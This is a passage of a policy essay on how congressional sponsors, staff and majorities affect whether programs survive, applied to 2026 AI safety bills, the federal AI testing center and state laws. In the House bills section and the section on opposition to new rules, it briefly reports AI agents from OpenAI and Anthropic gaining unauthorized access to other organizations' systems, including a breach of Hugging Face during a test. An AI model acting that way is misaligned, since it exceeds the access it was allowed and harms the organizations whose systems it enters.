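Most of the evidence on individual legislators concerns what they can obtain while in office. Berry and Fowler found that an ordinary committee seat brings little benefit, but studies that compare different members can suggest a large benefit. LSE's *In Congress committees are still at the center of pork barrel politics* (2015) reported that members of the House Appropriations Committee received about 150% more earmarks (money for specific local projects) than otherwise similar members.

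*Cardinals or Clerics?* (Berry and Fowler 2015) found that the ranking minority members of appropriations subcommittees, like the chairs, gained significantly more money from programs under their own subcommittee. This suggests that a champion who loses her chair because her party loses the majority may keep some influence over a program's money if she stays as the ranking minority member. However, Berry and Fowler's later summary of this research mentions only chairs.

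*Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget* (2020) challenges Berry and Fowler's data, which measure what the government spent. Agencies and others influence spending after Congress has provided the money, so the 2020 article compared these figures with appropriations for military construction. According to PoliSciData's *Spending vs Funding in Budget Research*, committee positions strongly influenced the appropriations, an effect that was not visible in the spending figures. Ordinary committee members may therefore be more useful to a program than Berry and Fowler concluded, though military bases are unusually easy to direct to a particular district.

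Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman measure members' influence over legislation rather than measuring money. Their Legislative Effectiveness Score, which Berry and Fowler also used, tracks each of a member's bills through five stages, from introduction to becoming law. Major policy changes count for more than bills to name post offices, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Who Are the Most Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* The average score in each Congress is 1, and one additional point roughly equals one more significant bill becoming law.

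By this measure, committee chairs have a very large advantage. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018), Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, including Volden and Wiseman, compared the same House members over time. Becoming a committee chair added about 3.3 points to a member's score, roughly quadrupling it. Chairs' scores averaged 4.66.

The score gives members no credit for amendments or for work on other people's bills, so it would have missed some of what patrons did for long-horizon risk programs. Nunn and Lugar's proposal passed the Senate as an amendment, and the first request for an asteroid study was a passage in a committee report. The score also ignores obstruction. A member who spends ten years blocking attempts to close a seed bank can score zero, even though obstruction may be the most valuable thing a patron does once a program exists.

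### What experienced aides contribute

Crosson and colleagues mainly studied staff. Using records of every personal aide in the House from 1994 to 2013, they added up the years that each office's legislative aides had worked in Congress and recorded how long the most experienced aide had served. The table shows the change in a member's effectiveness associated with five more years of each kind of experience. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval (a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) where the paper reports it in numbers.

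| Members | Five more years of experience | Change in effectiveness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Shared among all legislative aides | No clear change | – |
| Committee chairs | Shared among all legislative aides | About 14% | – |
| First-term members | Shared among all legislative aides | About 11% | Just above 0 to 21% |
| All | Most experienced aide | About 17% | 5% to 29% |
| Committee chairs | Most experienced aide | About 36% | – |
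| Others | Most experienced aide | About 14% | 3% to 24% |

One veteran aide seems to help a legislator more than the same number of years of experience spread across several aides. Neither a larger legislative staff nor a higher payroll was associated with greater effectiveness. In 2013 and 2014, fewer than a quarter of representatives employed a legislative aide with ten years' experience.

This makes the departure of a patron's staff more damaging than the number of jobs lost would suggest. Fong and colleagues found that most of those aides soon leave Congress. The patron's successor is often new to the House, and Crosson and colleagues report that the legislative aides in a first-term member's office had an average of 6.4 years of experience combined, compared with 13.3 years in other offices. First-term members are also among those who benefit most from experienced aides. A new representative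 who hired the harvest champion's old adviser could recover some of the expertise lost when the champion left. A 2017 study by Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan, cited by Crosson and colleagues, found that members who exchanged legislative staff had similar patterns of effectiveness.

The causal claim is weaker than Crosson and colleagues suggest. Following the same members over time removes lasting differences between them, but not changes in their interest in lawmaking. It therefore falls short of what Crosson and colleagues say it does, which is that it "fully counters" the objection that members who care about legislation hire better staff. A representative who becomes more interested in lawmaking may hire a veteran aide and introduce more serious bills in the same year, and the comparison would then attribute the change in bills to the aide. The results for first-term members compare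 different people, so even lasting differences between members could affect them.

The data also exclude committee staff, who did much of the work on the programs described earlier. The size of the effect that experienced committee staff have on lawmaking is still unknown, and Crosson and colleagues say that research on this effect would be valuable.

### What happens when members die

Deaths in office are useful to researchers because, unlike defeats, they don't result from a change in voters' views. Garro (2020), in *The Role of Connections in Congressional Lawmaking*, studied how the deaths of House members affected their colleagues from the same state. These colleagues had worked more closely with the member who died but were otherwise comparable to the rest of the House. Their legislative effectiveness fell by 16%, and by more if the member had chaired a committee. Most of the decline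 came in the early stages of a bill, when it needs a few key members' support to get a committee's attention.

This evidence suggests that a patron's death also weakens some of the people best placed to take over her work. However, Garro's paper is a preprint, and it measures new bills, not what happens to existing programs. The asteroid search does not fit the pattern closely, because after George Brown died, his fellow Californian Dana Rohrabacher continued to advance asteroid bills. But one member's record does not disprove an average effect, and Rohrabacher already chaired the subcommittee.

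*Crossing Over* studied parties using a mid-twentieth-century session of the Senate in which nearly a tenth of the senators died and control of the floor changed between the parties while little else did. The change in the majority affected which subjects the Senate took up and how individual senators behaved. The deaths mattered because they changed how many seats each party held, which supports coalition drift more than dependence on particular people.

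### A sponsor's exit and a program's survival

None of these studies measures whether a program is more likely to end after its own sponsor leaves the legislature, and no published study appears to do so.

In the most closely related study, *The politics of agency death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) applied survival models to the United Kingdom's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tried to make their mark by closing agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their performance targets were no safer than those that missed them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on yearly appropriations were somewhat less likely to be closed.

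A British minister directs a department and can close its agencies, so a founder's departure left an agency at risk from an ambitious successor. A new member of Congress usually has no such power, and is more likely to endanger the harvest champion's program by taking no interest in it. James and colleagues' finding applies more directly to American cabinet secretaries, or to a new committee chair who wants to replace a predecessor's favorite project.

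Researchers could in principle add the name of each program's main sponsor to a list like the one Berry, Burden and Howell compiled, then compare programs whose sponsors died with programs of the same age whose sponsors stayed. The main obstacle is that programs seldom end. Suppose the sponsors of 100 programs died and researchers followed each program for five years. At the ordinary risk of 1% a year, about five programs would end, and ten or more would end about 3% of the time. If losing a sponsor doubled the risk, about ten would end on average, but there would be ten or more endings only about 54% of the time, and researchers would have to treat nine as inconclusive.

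Researchers would also have trouble deciding which legislator to count as a program's sponsor. The asteroid survey became law as a section of a larger NASA bill, and the legislator whose name is on a bill may not be the one who protects the program later. Researchers would probably learn more from the same number of cases by studying yearly budgets and hearings, which can change every year, while a program can end only once.

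### Where the numbers fit the case histories

The asteroid search, the federal climate research program and nuclear threat reduction all continued after their patrons left office, but this is weak evidence of how much they depended on those patrons. If each program independently had the average 85% chance of lasting 20 years, the chance that all three would last that long was about 61%. Patrons may have greatly affected the programs' budgets and scope, but survival alone is not evidence of that. The 85% average is only a rough guide for threat reduction, because Berry, Burden and Howell did not study programs of that kind.

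The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment fits the finding on majorities, since a Democratic Congress created the office in 1972 and Republicans closed it within a year of taking control. The closure fits the finding on age less well, because the office was 23 years old and should have been past its period of highest risk. The Europa lander lost its funding soon after it first received its own money and just after the House changed hands, when a program would be expected to face higher risk based on the statistics.

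Small programs generally end more often than large ones, but the asteroid search survived for years on less than $4 million, perhaps because it was a minor activity inside a large agency. A separate asteroid agency with the same budget might have been easier to end.

The statistical findings and the case histories conflict most clearly over presidents. Berry, Burden and Howell found no clear effect from a new party in the White House, but presidents had a large influence in all three long case histories. The asteroid search grew with President Obama's plans for astronauts, threat reduction came to depend on presidents' own budget requests, and climate research lost projects under President Trump in 2025. Part of the explanation is that the study's data end in 2003 and that it tested for a change of party, when presidents of the same party can want very different things. Kasdin and McCann's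 result on budget requests fits the three cases better.

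## Who sponsors AI safety in legislatures, and what rests on them

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, while its members are still debating the first federal safety rules for the most advanced AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections of November 3, 2026, gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Most of the legislators behind the main AI safety bills will stay in Congress, but several will have much more or much less power. President Trump, who opposes most AI regulation, can still veto the bills Congress passes.

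### The Senate talks lose their Democrat

John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, first introduced an AI bill in 2023. In 2026 they began revising it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models.

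The effort stalled within three weeks of looking close to success. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 16, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

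In November Klobuchar won the governorship of Minnesota, so she will leave the Senate in January. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint U.S. Senate successor* reported that she expects to appoint her own interim successor. The appointee will serve only until a special election in November 2027 and, according to FOX 9's *What happens to Amy Klobuchar's US Senate seat*, would not automatically be the party's nominee. Thune and Cruz will keep their seats but lose the posts that let them schedule a vote or a markup.

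The talks stalled five weeks before Klobuchar's election, so her departure can't explain the stall, although her campaign may have left her less time to negotiate. If public concern leads legislators to champion AI safety, another Democrat should soon take her place in the talks. Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

### Two House bills and a proposed ban

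Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents. A new under secretary of commerce could license the organizations that carry out the reviews, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if that development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

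The bill's sponsors now disagree about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Their first draft, in June, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead let stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

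Obernolte also came close to losing his seat. He won by only a few thousand votes in a district that California's Democratic leaders had redrawn to be safely Republican, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (2026). In a wave election, a sponsor with a safe seat is therefore more likely to lose it than the district's boundaries suggest.

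In November, House Democrats elected Ted Lieu of California chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

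Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A sponsor who knows the subject well could correct this before a vote, which is one reason expertise still matters when there is plenty of support.

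Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. On September 3 they announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. Sanders will probably become chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions in January, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

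| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Change in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced July 23; Trahan is rewriting it | Trahan joins the majority, Obernolte the minority |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | With the House Homeland Security Committee | Lieu joins the majority's leadership |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Announced September 3 | Sanders probably becomes a committee chair |
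| Revised Senate safety bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Talks stalled in September | Klobuchar leaves; Thune and Cruz lose their posts |

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets on January 3, so someone will have to reintroduce each of these proposals.

The bills also give the work to different parts of the government. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and the Kill Switch Act on Homeland Security. A third House bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before companies release them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bills go through different committees, so one unwilling chair could block one of them but not all.

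John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work together. Cruz objected that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, asked for specifics. Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, had not taken a position.

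### What the lame-duck session took up

Obernolte and Lieu both wanted to pass AI legislation before January. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that House Republicans hoped to approve a bill Obernolte had cowritten in the summer before they lost their majority. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could enact the shutdown powers he proposed in the lame-duck session.

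Exports of AI chips to China received more attention, partly because of a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips. Members of both parties tried to add export limits to the yearly defense authorization, the kind of bill that once carried threat reduction. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, as of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, while the House-passed version had no comparable ban. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions.

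Model safety had no such legislative vehicle. On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress had no clear consensus on what a final safety bill should contain or whether it should override state laws.

### The case against new federal rules

Trump doubts the motives of the companies that ask for regulation. On September 14, two days after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, Trump asked when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also regards the industry as critical to global competition and to the American stock market. Johnson objected more moderately that Congress should not rush AI legislation.

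Suspicion of the companies is a good reason to examine any rule they help write, but it does little to justify dismissing the danger, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

The Cato Institute opposes bans and moratoriums because of their effects on innovation. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, the institute points out that AI disinformation did not disrupt the 2024 and 2026 elections as feared. That is fair evidence that people can overestimate a new technology's harms. It is weaker evidence that they overestimate the risk of cyberattacks or a loss of control, where companies and voters have no comparable record of false alarms to learn from.

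The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the technology industry's main trade group in this debate, objects more to differing state rules than to a federal law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued on December 1 that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumed rather than measured.

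Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that states had acted because Congress had not. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to suspending state powers for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### From about 25 members to a caucus of 26

In March 2026 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed at a Washington conference that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members were following AI policy seriously, MeriTalk reported. He said the others were serious people but did not have technical backgrounds. He was also pessimistic about a bipartisan law, given Congress's record on climate change, immigration and the national debt.

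By autumn, more of Beyer's colleagues were willing to act publicly. On September 16, he and Rep. Lori Trahan led a letter from ten House members, three of them Republicans, asking House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists Obernolte and Lieu among the signers. On November 19, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It had 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

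These numbers do not show that serious interest has grown. The House's AI task force in the previous Congress, which Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired, already had 24 members. Beyer's figure was also a guess about how closely people followed the subject, whereas joining a caucus takes little effort. A caucus is informal and cannot mark up a bill or send one to the floor. This one plans to convene developers, independent experts and officials to brief members after an AI incident, which could spread knowledge beyond the few offices that have it now.

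The larger change was among voters. In an exit poll, 56% of them called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Legislators' wish to claim credit, which Mayhew described, used to discourage work on AI risks but may now encourage it, at least for measures that voters can see.

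### The federal testing center rests on the executive branch

The main federal body for testing AI models has never depended on any single member of Congress. The Biden administration created it in the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

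CAISI's legal authority comes from executive decisions, so an administration can rename it, change its purpose or close it without a vote in Congress. Lewis found that agencies created by executive decision end more often than those Congress creates by statute. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have written existing federal AI programs into law. The bill that Vedomosti describes would establish CAISI by statute and set aside $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, though appropriators could still provide less.

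The center now receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 8, 2026). If each job costs $200,000, as assumed for the harvest program, that would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

CAISI has defenders, but they have not prevented its decline. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and the center had not resumed publishing them by November. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, but the center tests OpenAI's models, so the company may value government expertise without wanting unfavorable results made public.

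The center's knowledge is most at risk. Staff have left, and in April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. Independent evaluators have some of the same expertise. But Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, and AI companies can restrict their access or stop using them.

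Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The threat reduction program gained from similar closeness once presidents began requesting its budget, but the Clinton administration wanted it to grow. The Trump administration's June 2 order on advanced AI explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models under its testing framework.

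### Britain's institute after Rishi Sunak

The United Kingdom's AI testing institute also lost its founding patron, Rishi Sunak. His government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. As prime minister, Sunak could tell a department to do the work, while legislators such as George Brown and Sam Nunn had to persuade colleagues.

Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Biden left the White House six months later. Their successors kept the institutes they inherited and renamed them in 2025. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, has fared much better than the American one, now called CAISI. According to the Associated Press, CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

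The loss of a founder therefore cannot explain CAISI's weakness by itself. The successor's wishes seem to matter more when a program rests on executive decisions. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's did not object to testing advanced models, whereas Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI soon after returning to office. The British case also does not fit the finding by James and colleagues that ministers tend to close agencies their predecessors created, though one institute surviving for two years is little evidence against a study of several decades.

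### State sponsors move on or lose

State legislators have been more successful than members of Congress. By the trade association's count, they introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Two of the best-known laws on advanced models came from Scott Wiener, a California state senator, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Bores's law, the RAISE Act, imposes broadly similar duties.

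Both men ran for the US House in 2026, and political groups funded by AI companies and investors spent millions of dollars on their races. Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others, spent $8 million against Bores in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First, which favors stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost in June, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener won in November, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

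The effect of the money is hard to judge. Bores lost even though the side supporting him outspent the side opposing him nearly two to one on the issue. Across the country, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve that news organizations called. That count combines the two industries, so it cannot show the effect of AI money alone.

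The spending may still affect which legislators are willing to sponsor AI safety. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money there did more to shape candidates' views on AI. A state legislator who watched Bores lose might decide to sponsor something else. After the November results, Bores drew the opposite lesson, that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

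The laws that Wiener and Bores wrote remain in force, but other state legislators will now have to defend those laws, question the agencies that enforce them and amend them as the technology changes. Laws can change a great deal after enactment. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Rutinel won his seat in Congress six months later, so his departure for Washington cannot have caused the change.

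More sponsors are emerging in other states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the trade association's request for a veto. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill in Utah that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and protect employees who disclose problems. Congress could still override much of this work. Wiener will join Congress in January and will have a vote on whether federal law should replace his state law.

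### Whether attention can replace a patron

One member's departure is now less likely to end discussion of AI safety in Congress, because there are so many bills and sponsors. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry by mid-September. If Obernolte had lost his seat, the House would still have had Moran and the other Republicans in the new caucus.

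Passing a law is harder, and individual members matter more to it. Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take all the Democrats plus 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Only seven Republicans helped found the caucus. A Republican who understands the subject and can persuade colleagues is therefore much harder to replace than another Democratic sponsor. If Trahan breaks with Obernolte, it would do more damage than one would expect from the new House majority.

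Congress has already had one period of wide interest in AI that produced little. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, organized nine private forums for senators, and his bipartisan group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data still failed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy of the forums, which left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both explanations are plausible, but the bills stalled while he was still majority leader, so a powerful sponsor and wide interest in the issue were not enough to pass them.

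Much of the attention to AI in 2026 was about data centers rather than catastrophic risk. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict the centers. A legislator can respond to these voters by limiting electricity costs or the use of farmland, without changing how dangerous models are tested.

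If AI progress slowed in 2027 and two years passed without a serious incident, the federal bills would lapse again in January 2029, and few members would gain anything by reintroducing them. The accord that Trump and the leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so the companies could gradually stop following it. The administration of the day would decide CAISI's budget and duties. State laws would last longest, because legislators would have to vote to repeal them, though agencies could enforce them less and less.

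A slowdown would also reduce the need for some of this work, but progress might resume after the people who understood the rules had left. A statute for CAISI would resemble the climate research act of 1990 more than the failed limits on emissions, since it would impose few costs on companies and at least one of them wants the center to have more money. Its supporters probably have a better chance of passing it while voters are still worried, and they will need a sponsor willing to work on a small agency while colleagues compete over shutdown powers and bans.

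## Measures that let a program outlast its patron

A legislator who wants her program to continue without her has to prepare while still in office. She can share the work with colleagues, train staff who will stay, write the program into law, secure its budget, or give people outside Congress a reason to defend it. Each measure replaces part of what a patron provides, and most require her to give something up, such as credit, time or a stronger mandate.

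### Sponsors from both parties and both chambers

Adding a sponsor from the other party is often the quickest measure, because it takes a conversation instead of a vote. It protects the program if a wave election removes several members of one party at once. It may also protect the law, since Congress repeals laws passed by one party more often than laws passed by both.

A sponsor in the other chamber also helps protect a program. Senators serve six-year terms, during which every House seat comes up for election three times. The chambers must also agree on a final text, so a Senate that supports the program can restore what the House cuts, as it did several times for nuclear threat reduction.

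A sponsor recruited from the other party will usually want a concession, and the agreement may not hold. Obernolte and Trahan, for example, now disagree about overriding state laws. Bipartisan sponsorship also fails when a whole party turns against the subject, as Republicans did on climate change.

### Successors who already hold a seat

Rohrabacher already chaired the space subcommittee when George Brown died. A patron can try to arrange such an overlap. She might let a junior colleague lead a hearing, lend him her adviser to draft an amendment, and make sure he gets the credit. She should start several years before she expects to leave, since a member she recruits in her last year will have little seniority and barely know the program when she leaves.

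There is little evidence for this measure. The asteroid search is a single case, and nothing suggests that Brown recruited Rohrabacher. Garro found that a member's death makes close colleagues less effective, which suggests that heirs also need allies of their own.

A patron has little control over who succeeds her. In a safe district, the primary decides who wins the seat, and outside money can sway the primary. *Stand With the People*, published by Common Dreams, describes a New York Times analysis which found that Leading the Future and Public First Action spent a combined $52.6 million on safe seats. The patron would do better to recruit support for the program from colleagues who already represent other districts.

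### Staff who know the subject

If Crosson and colleagues are right about veteran aides, persuading the next chair to keep one adviser who has followed a program for ten years may be worth more than hiring several new advisers.

The majority party hires most committee experts, so a change of majority can remove them. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…*, reported in October that no House member seemed to employ an aide who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran is now hiring one for the next Congress. He sits on none of the committees that handle major AI bills, so he cannot rely on their staff. His adviser will not lose the job if the majority changes, but probably would if Moran left Congress.

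Congress can avoid relying on a single patron by employing experts who work for both parties. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment. That office's last budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars, and one policy analyst says an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators in March for a new body, comparable to the Congressional Research Service, to support Congress's own work on AI. Such a body would not depend on any one member staying in office, but Congress could still defund it, as it did the nonpartisan Office of Technology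 Assessment.

Fellowships bring in expertise faster. The nonprofit TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices in 11 years, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a Roll Call column. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 group, who advise on subjects from AI to energy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays its fellows $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year to work for one or two years in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly in how policy work is done, and then fellows and offices choose each other.

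Fellows can do a great deal to preserve knowledge of a program if they stay, but little if they leave after a year. The Senate Commerce Committee has hired at least one Horizon fellow full-time. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that government needed permanent, in-house expertise of the kind fellows provide.

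### The dispute over privately paid fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. The foundation is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows. Horizon fellows worked for all three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation. Another Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who was proposing licenses for AI developers.

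Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, so a licensing rule that kept out smaller rivals might have helped companies tied to the donor. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon obscured where the money came from.

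Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies. Senate offices said that elected members made the decisions, and one added that senior aides supervised its fellow. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most.

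The claim of neutrality is the weakest part of this reply. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship valued ideological diversity but would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. A donor can have influence without instructing anyone, because its choice of which fields to fund affects which experts Congress hears from.

The dispute continued in 2024, when Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that outside-paid AI advisers might be serving their organizations' funders instead of the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who had joined the Biden White House from a Georgetown University center funded by Open Philanthropy, said he had followed every ethics rule and that President Trump had hired AI experts under the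 same law. In his case, the government reimbursed the university for his salary. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The transfer weakens the suspicion that he sought personal profit but does not address the concern about influence.

A better defense of fellowships is that Congress would still depend on outside interests without them. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet with Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, almost ten times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organization. An office without a fellow might depend even more on such companies.

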